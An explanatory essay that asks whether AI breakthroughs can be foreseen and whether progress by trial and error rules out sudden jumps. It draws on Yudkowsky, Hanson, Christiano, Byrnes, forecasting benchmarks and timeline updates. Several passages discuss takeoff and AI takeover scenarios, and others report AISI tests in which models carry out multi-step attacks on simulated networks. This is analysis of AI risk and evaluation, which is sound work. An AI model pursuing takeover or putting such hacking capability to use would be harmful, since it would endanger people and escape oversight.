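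The transformer combined attention, which dates from 2014, with other recent inventions that helped researchers train deep networks. Counting it as one innovation makes progress look more sudden than counting its parts separately would. The study also stops in 2023, so for reasoning models it cites an outside estimate that the new training method improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. That would make it one of the larger steps.

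### How far small experiments carry over

Trial and error works best when each trial needs few resources, as has been the case in AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers needed. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3 three years later took almost 8,000 times as much. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed hardly any, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a model.

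The trials are getting more expensive. Excluding those nine, the compute behind a new innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett's figures also understate what the research cost, because they cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts and the later, larger tests that showed an idea was worth using in a leading model. If Gundlach's team is right, those larger tests matter a lot, since a small experiment could show that the transformer was good but not how good it would become.

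*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an AI agent that improved an image-recognition network by trial and error, changing one thing at a time and keeping whatever helped. Over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments, the agent first raised accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 69.7% to 96.6%, then moved on to harder sets. One early change, adding a simple processing layer after each attention step, produced 79.5% of the gain on the first set. A long plateau followed, in which only six of 29 ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

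This resembles Gundlach's pattern, but it is weak evidence that progress naturally comes in large jumps. The result comes from one run by one agent, and the added layer is a standard part of every transformer, so the starting design lacked something any expert would have included. The layer's contribution also depends on when it is measured. Adding it to the poor early design raised accuracy by 21.4 points, but removing it later from a much better design lowered accuracy by only 1.07 points.

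Some of the agent's findings reversed when it moved to a larger network and a harder set of images. Blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy by 0.68 points on the first task but raised it by 0.77 on the second. The agent did not recheck its earlier choices until the researchers prompted it to. Since the network and the images changed together, the harder images may have contributed to the reversal as much as the larger network did.

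Results from small models therefore predict the effects of modest refinements fairly well, at least across the range that Gundlach's team tested, but they are much less reliable for new architectures. Extended downwards, the team's two curves cross at around 10¹³ operations, and below that point the LSTM would have the lower loss. Nobody works at that scale, and the team's experiments did not go that low. But a new design could similarly do worse than today's transformers at small scales and better at large ones, with a far higher crossing point. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would see a worse result and drop it.

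## Can a breakthrough be seen coming when no theory explains it?

A breakthrough that no theory explains can sometimes be predicted, though usually only roughly, and people close to the work tend to see it coming long before anyone else. Having a theory helps less than one might expect. Nuclear physicists had a good one and still misjudged atomic energy. A 2020 forecast correctly predicted much of the AI boom by extending trends in computing, without any theory of intelligence.

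### The argument from lack of understanding

People often argue that human-level AI must be far off because nobody understands intelligence. The argument depends on two further premises that its supporters rarely state: that people can't build something before they understand it, and that understanding intelligence will take a long time.

A technology does not always need a theory that explains it. Newcomen built a working engine without a theory of heat, and Appert preserved food without knowing about microbes. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding involved, although it took hundreds of millions of years. It is also doubtful that a technology must come long after the science behind it, since the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

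A weaker version of the argument, that AI researchers might get stuck without a theory, is more reasonable. NACA's engineers got stuck on their engine cowling until Theodorsen's team worked out how the air was moving. But researchers developed the transformer without much theory, and nobody can say which future steps will need a theory. Ignorance about intelligence is therefore a better reason to distrust confident predictions of when a breakthrough will come than to expect it to come late.

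### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known reply to the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he discussed AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work (AGI). He argued that researchers who say AGI is fifty years away are mostly reporting that they don't see how to build it, and that they would feel the same if it were two years away. He added that their own knowledge is a poor guide because the date depends on what the best-informed team in the world knows.

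"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes its title from a 1968 psychology experiment in which a room filled with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, since smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than the alarm is. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign of it and anyone who acted on one would risk looking foolish.

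He also thought researchers were wrong to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. Companies pay them to do whatever is still hard, so their work always feels hard, even as their tools improve. He asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had once barely managed. The most common answer was five.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a program scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, so the Winograd prediction probably held for its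 two years but not for much longer.

He found more evidence that long forecasts were not well thought out in a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave even odds that it would happen within 121 years. Others, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave even odds within 44 years. The first group had already given dates for several easier occupations, and a reader of the essay suggested that they may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent, which would partly explain the gap. Even so, an estimate that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is not very reliable.

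### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky argues from history that even inventors fail to see their own inventions coming. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Wilbur told this story himself in a speech in France in 1908. His pessimism followed a summer of poor results with the 1901 glider. By the end of that year the brothers had their wind-tunnel measurements, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent, so he can hardly have still expected to wait fifty years.

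According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. The figure seems to come from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't prove that Fermi forecast badly. By the spring of 1939, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later thought nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the reference.

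The third case is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus. Yudkowsky says that in 1933 Rutherford dismissed energy from fission as "moonshine", but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford meant getting power by bombarding atoms with particles, and he was right about the methods he knew. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

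In 1933, Rutherford and other physicists had enough theory to calculate from the masses of atoms that nuclei contain enormous amounts of energy. But they couldn't tell whether anyone would be able to release it, because that depended on a property of uranium that nobody had observed. Once physicists knew about fission, many quickly saw that a bomb might be possible, which gave them about six years' warning. Most other people learned of the possibility from the news about Hiroshima.

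Forecasters can be surprised in this way without having made a mistake, as a reader replying to Yudkowsky showed with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, the average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 after any number of failures, even just before the 1 appears. If a breakthrough depends on one discovery with a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is likewise always 20 years, and a forecaster who says so in the final year has made no error. A more useful forecast would give the chance over a fixed period. Within five years it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which is high enough to justify some preparation. But if a breakthrough needs many steps that people can observe, forecasters should expect a shorter wait after each one.

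### Disagreement before the breakthrough

Korzekwa found that experts nearly always disagreed about which methods would work until somebody succeeded. Sometimes they disagreed about basic facts, as Thomson and Whitehouse did over the Atlantic cable. Alexander Fleming insisted that penicillin, which he had discovered, was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection.

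Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from confusion. The penicillin researchers mostly knew what they didn't know. They disagreed about whether the drug would dissolve, stay stable and cure patients, but they agreed that the mould made a substance that stopped bacteria growing. He suggests that important advances have come from uncertain communities rather than confused ones. He accepts that flight may be an exception, because in 1903 some experts were still arguing about how birds soar.

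The distinction between uncertainty and confusion is appealing but hard to apply, and Korzekwa admits that he can't define it precisely. AI researchers agree about how to train a network and measure its loss, which suggests they are merely uncertain. But they disagree about what intelligence is and whether current methods could produce all of it, which looks more like confusion.

Disagreement among experts is weak evidence of how close a breakthrough is. If experts disagree 90% of the time both when a breakthrough is close and when it isn't, a forecaster learns nothing from their disagreement.

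Law argues in *Theory-Free Takeoff* that AI advances through trial and error, not scientific revolutions, and doesn't need theory. *Takes on Takeoff*, a forum post, bases a forecast on a similar view. Because experiments have often driven progress, it predicts that one company will stumble onto AGI some months before its rivals, instead of several companies reaching it together. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which had a lead of about two months before other reasoning models began to appear. But this example also suggests that rivals can catch up quickly once they know that something works.

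### The breakthroughs that never came

Yudkowsky chose his cases because they were surprising. People rarely retell accurate forecasts, such as an engineer's correct estimate that a bridge would take four years. Wilbur Wright's remark is famous because he was wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often experts overestimate the time a breakthrough will take.

Forecasters have also often predicted breakthroughs too early, especially in AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a person can do. In a 2017 MetaFilter thread about Yudkowsky's essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one member complained that AI had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Yudkowsky argues that people said "fifty years" both when flight was decades away and when it was nearly there,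 so such a forecast is little help in judging how close a breakthrough is. By the same reasoning, a forecast of "ten years" is little help either.

Recent public predictions about AI have a mixed record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny and biased sample, and some of the misses were only a little early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but by May 2026 his company said that its Claude models were writing 80% of its own code.

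Tinkering also tends to leave visible prototypes. Wilbur Wright lectured to engineers in Chicago about the brothers' gliders in September 1901, and an engineering society printed the lecture. Anyone who followed gliding could have known that the Wrights were ahead. In AI, each generation of language models has been a public prototype of the next. But people don't know at the time which prototypes matter. Yudkowsky points out that respected thinkers were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown.

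The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early achievements that would warn of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the reply that these warnings help only if they come long enough before the danger. Nobody knows how long that interval would be in AI.

Secrecy can hide prototypes altogether, although outsiders sometimes notice the secrecy itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If an AI company suddenly stopped publishing on a promising topic, an outsider might similarly learn something from that, but not how far the company had got.

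### Testing forecasts on 4,760 scientific advances

Famous anecdotes can't show how predictable science is in general. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more systematically, using AI models as forecasters. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. The models predict whether an advance will happen, which approach will achieve it and when it will appear, and they propose their own solution to the problem. The main results are for advances made public after a model's training data ended.

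The models were much better at guessing how an advance would happen than at guessing whether or when it would. The best of them, GPT-5.4, picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a specific result would be achieved by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, and none of the six models did better than 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, their proposals were often feasible but seldom resembled what the scientists did.

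The models usually predicted dates that were too late. For instance, GPT-5.4 predicted that one finding about opioid painkillers would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months, compared with more than two years for GPT-4o, a much older model.

Some of this lateness comes from the design of the test. Suppose half of a group of similar advances will arrive in 2025 and half in 2035, and a forecaster can't tell which is which. Guessing 2030 for all of them is sensible and unbiased. But a benchmark that includes only advances made by March 2026 would make every guess look five years late. CUSP also has some questions about events that hadn't happened yet, which avoid this problem. In one, a score on a test of computer use stood at 79.6% in April 2026, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so the next month,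 earlier than any model had predicted, but this is only one example.

AI was the easiest field to date. Wu and colleagues scored each predicted date as

score = e^(−0.1 × error in months)

so a perfect guess gets 1 and a guess ten months out gets 0.37. The average score was 0.48 for AI, compared with 0.29 for medicine and 0.20 for chemistry. If every guess in a field had been equally wrong, these scores would mean errors of about 7, 12 and 16 months. AI was not more predictable in other ways. The models picked the right approach only 53% of the time in AI, compared with 64% in neuroscience, and they were close to chance in every field at judging whether an advance would happen.

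In a test on 100 AI advances, people made better predictions than GPT-4o when both had the same background information. People were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for the model, and they also did better at predicting the approach and the date. But they took the test after many of the events had happened, so some may have half-remembered the answers despite instructions to skip anything they recognised. The results still suggest that informed people can foresee a fair amount about AI over a year or two, but provide little evidence about breakthroughs decades away.

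### Forecasts of AI since 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made the most influential long-range forecast of the early 2020s without trying to explain intelligence. She estimated how much compute it might take to train AGI, using several rough guesses such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated when AI developers would have that much, allowing for better algorithms, and got a date around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but judges her date to be about twenty years too late, based on newer forecasts rather than the actual arrival of AGI.

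A method like Cotra's can be right about what drives progress and still give a very wrong date. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times as much effective compute as was available in 2020. Developers will have enough in 2050 if effective compute grows tenfold every three years, but in 2030 if it grows tenfold every year.

Forecasters have mostly been too cautious over shorter periods, too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

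The programmer Andrej Karpathy made a remark similar to Wilbur Wright's in October 2025, when he said that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to get working. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the new agents surprised most people, including him. Sceptics had argued that useful agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on those problems. More data, more compute and reinforcement learning had just made each step more reliable.

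Small gains in reliability can make a large difference to a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time. To someone who delegates only when the agent will probably succeed, the agent seems to suddenly become useful. Someone who had measured the error rate on each step could have predicted this without knowing why the rate was falling.

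The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times as such measurements came in. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved to later dates at the end of 2025. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed that change, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went much further toward earlier dates.

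| Published | What the group forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows that year |
| December 2025 | Fully automated coding in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moves his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

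The rows describe different milestones, so they don't show a single forecast date moving back and forth. In November 2026 the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by the end of 2027.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of this size was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

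Other forecasters made similar changes that month. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) connects the new forecasts to AI's growing role in speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had helped popularise the case for slower progress, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months.

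The evidence behind these revisions is limited. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, some critics thought that Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute explained the faster progress. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he first endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He objects that they concern only how quickly AI can automate AI research. They can't show whether an automated researcher would soon surpass experts in other fields, where useful data may be much harder to collect.

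The reactions to METR's report fit Yudkowsky's prediction that any sign of AGI would be open to argument. Some people in AI safety said the report made them feel physically ill, while others thought it proved little. He seems to have been less right about embarrassment keeping people quiet, since by July 2026 more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

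## Does progress by trial and error make sudden jumps in AI unlikely?

Trial and error makes it less likely that one new idea will transform AI overnight, but it does little to rule out sudden changes in what AI can do. A series of small improvements can turn a system that nearly always fails a long task into one that usually finishes it. In recent years AI progress has mostly sped up rather than jumped, and the jumps that researchers have measured put AI months, not decades, ahead of its past trend. A jump of a few months may be enough to cause serious trouble in computer hacking.

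### Four arguments

The dispute goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought AI would develop gradually over decades or centuries, with each invention helping people make the next, as the steam engine helped them make the railway.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson argued from history that most innovation consists of small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then, and that big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. His example was locomotives. The best one available has improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Unless AI is unusual, no team is likely to get far ahead of the rest through a single discovery.

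Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. If AI research were unusually lumpy, meaning that more of its progress came from a few large advances, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He says that citations are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and that the most cited papers get a fairly small share of the total.

This citation test can easily miss a large advance. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, no paper can get more than 10,000 citations from them, even if it is a thousand times more useful than a paper that gets 100. Hanson considered a similar objection, that citations may reflect an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, but thinks this unlikely. Direct measurements of AI progress are better evidence, and they count somewhat against him. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a single design, the transformer,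 accounted for most of the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023.

In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too late, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about lumpiness, because small steps in quick succession would have made his estimate just as wrong as one big leap.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. Even the worse version would be enormously valuable, so many people would be trying to build it. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made a fortune in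 the meantime.

People call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In 2021 he put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30%.

Yudkowsky thinks a small difference in design can make a large difference in effect. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he gave the example of the nuclear reactor that Fermi's team built in Chicago. Whether a reactor's chain reaction grows or dies out depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose two reactors that look almost identical each start with 1,000 fissions. After 10,000 generations, the reaction in a reactor with a factor of 0.999 has almost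 certainly died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million fissions in the last generation.

Yudkowsky also gives other examples. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aircraft, but none was a working aeroplane that just flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin that contained 95% of its ideas and attracted a tenth of its users' transactions. He concludes that a small group could find the missing piece of general intelligence while weaker systems were still having little effect on the world. He adds that regulation might hold back the weaker systems, since an AI that can design a house still needs permission to build it.

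Fermi's nuclear chain reaction crossed a threshold, but it didn't surprise his team. They measured the reactor's activity as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and they knew roughly which layer would take the neutron multiplication factor past 1, the point at which the reaction sustains itself. Someone who had looked only at the reactor's power output would have had almost no warning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a more extreme jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually replace them with a very different, far more efficient kind of AI. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks that it is a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and that nobody has yet worked out how to copy it.

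Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train this kind of AI to human level. Once it did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent, which could take two years or less. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, where the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes expects the last stage to be quick because a brain-like AI would have to work most things out for itself. Language models instead imitate human writing, so they become useful early but then struggle to go beyond what people know. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. By this reasoning, most of the research would happen while the new AI still looked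 useless.

| | Main premise | Conclusion | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | AI advances like other technologies, through many small innovations | No team gets far ahead through one discovery | A few innovations that each make whole systems much better |
| Christiano | Valuable goals attract many people, who build weaker versions first | AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives | A huge gain from a method that hardly anyone had invested in |
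| Yudkowsky | A small change in design can push a system past a threshold | Weaker systems may have little effect before the jump | A long period in which weaker systems transform the economy |
| Byrnes | Intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack | A new kind of AI becomes superintelligent within about two years of looking useful | Language models becoming superintelligent first |

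### How they answer one another

Much of the argument is about one example, the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our mental equipment but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select animals for their usefulness. Because AI developers are trying to build useful machines, he expects them to give those machines general abilities as early as they can and improve those abilities steadily.

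Yudkowsky accepts that evolution selected for different things but doesn't think this matters much. He argues that, however it happened, a small change to an ape's brain led to an animal that could build nuclear power stations, so such changes must be possible. Hanson doubts that there was one decisive change. He says research on human uniqueness suggests that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. He adds that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would affect his view.

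I think the human example is fairly good evidence that small changes in a mind can eventually have huge effects, but much weaker evidence that the effects would come quickly or that one group would get them all. Humans with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a power station, and they learned how to do it from one another. Yudkowsky would reply that tens of thousands of years is very short on evolution's timescale, but it is unclear how to convert that timescale into a software company's.

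Christiano's argument has a different weakness. It predicts smooth progress in crowded fields, but people can disagree about what counts as a field. In 1903 many people were working on flight if we include balloons and airships, but few were working seriously on aeroplanes. AI as a whole is now extremely crowded, while a particular alternative to language models may have only a handful of researchers.

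His answer is that new methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a large field, investors notice a promising one and fund it well before it catches up, so outsiders can see it coming. This answer is strong when the new method gradually improves on something people already measure, but it doesn't work against Byrnes, who thinks the new kind of AI he has in mind would have nothing to show investors until it was nearly finished.

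Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that were possible many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The list is weak because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases.

Byrnes's better example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A proof would earn a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had found one when he wrote in 2025. A large reward evidently doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. A long search also doesn't prove that the answer is complicated, because, as Byrnes points out, many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

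Byrnes's critics can also argue that language models will find the new kind of AI themselves, which would make its arrival part of a gradual speeding-up of AI research. Byrnes predicts that language models will only ever help researchers the way search engines and programming tools do. But METR guesses that AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that language models already help more than that. Byrnes isn't sure it matters whether people or language models find the new AI. He considers the period before its arrival a lesser problem, which most safety researchers are already working on, and is more concerned with what happens afterwards.

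Christiano's side, which expects a gradual transition, can argue that developers will use larger models, faster chips and many copies to make up for an AI's weaknesses well before it reaches human level, so these advantages won't all arrive at once. Byrnes answers that some specific ingredient must then be holding progress back, and that people can't keep saying it is a different one. He can't think of an ingredient that would let a brain-like AI become impressive and then delay its further progress for years.

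Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends heavily on what he can think of, and it is little more than a guess because nobody has built a brain-like AI. Diesel designed his engine from good theory and still needed four years of testing to make it work.

### How small gains add up to a jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right, because the same improvement can look smooth on one measure and sudden on another. The coding agents of late 2025 are an example, since small gains in reliability made them useful for long tasks. In general, if a task has *n* steps, an AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing is

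success = pⁿ

If the task has 50 steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes 0.5% of its attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes 60.5%. The table shows a hypothetical AI whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 73% |

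The developers in this example make equal progress every year. But a customer who needs the AI to succeed more than half the time wouldn't buy it until year 3. If the developers released a model only every three years, the success rate would appear to jump from 0.5% to 53%.

Tinkering is well suited to producing jumps like this. One engineer cleans up the training data, another fixes a bug in how the AI uses a web browser, and a third trains it on harder problems. None of them needs a new theory or makes a famous discovery. Their combined work would still surprise the customer, even though it fits Hanson's description of innovation completely.

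The formula exaggerates the effect in one way, because real AI agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. It also assumes all steps are equally hard. If one step is far harder than the others, the AI may improve for years without finishing the task, then finish it almost every time once it can do that step.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate this. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

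If every step had been equally hard and every mistake final, a 30% success rate would mean getting each step right about 96% of the time. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would succeed in only 3% of its attempts, and would probably fail all ten. So a fairly modest gain in reliability is enough for a model to complete a task that no model has completed before. The same calculation predicts an average of 18 completed steps, not far from the 22 that AISI observed. But with only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

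Counting completed steps gives much more warning than counting completed attacks. A model that reaches step 15 one year and step 20 the next is getting closer to completing the attack, even though it failed both times.

### What AI's record shows so far

Earlier AI breakthroughs mostly fall short of AI Impacts' standard for a jump, which is ten years of progress at once. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won an annual image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%. The winning rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's improvement would have taken about four years instead of one, so it was roughly three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts tried other ways of measuring the error rate and found no jump of more than ten years.

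Three years of progress is a lot for a contest that was only in its third year, although two earlier results are hardly enough to establish a trend. AlexNet also led much of the field to change methods, which probably mattered more than its score. A measure that doesn't count AlexNet as remarkable may therefore not be the right one for AI.

Chess is a clearer case of gradual progress. AI Impacts looked at the rating of the best chess program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and again found no discontinuity of more than ten years. A player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. A program gaining 50 points a year would take eight years to go from the lower score to the higher against a champion whose rating stayed the same. People who followed the ratings could see that programs were approaching the level of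 human champions.

Progress in Go was more abrupt. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, added only a few ideas to existing AI and still broke the trend in Go. Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was in line with the lumps computing had produced over the previous 70 years. Both descriptions seem fair, since AlphaGo was a real jump in Go but gave nobody a comparable lead in anything else.

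Epoch AI found that recent language models began improving faster in 2024 on two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, and the best score had been rising 90% faster since April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It had been growing 40% faster since October 2024.

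In Epoch's published scores, the record rose by about 18 points in the 28 months before April 2024, or eight a year, and by about 27 points in the next 19 months, or 17 a year. The largest single step after April 2024 came that December, when OpenAI's o1 scored almost six points above the record set three months earlier. At the earlier rate of eight points a year, a six-point gain would take nine months, so o1 came about six months early, which AI Impacts would not have counted as a discontinuity.

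Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

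The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so the test may not capture what companies have been training them to do. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

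The cause is also uncertain. The index began to rise faster around April 2024, but the first well-known reasoning model didn't appear until that September. Either the estimated date is off by a few months or reasoning models are only part of the explanation. A point on the index may also represent different amounts of ability at the top and bottom of the scale, so "90% faster" is less precise than it sounds.

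### Recent jumps in hacking

The best evidence of sudden progress since then comes from hacking. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Chauvin, Barry and colleagues collected the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. People reported many more flaws after Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software, but those organisations were also spending far more on searching for them.

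According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI couldn't yet tell whether these results were the start of a new trend or a one-time jump.

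In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. But he thought that this ability was itself effectively a break, and that hacking had crossed a frightening threshold. His explanation suits both sides of the debate, because Mythos needed no mysterious new idea, as Hanson would expect, but could do things that worried people who had watched the trend closely.

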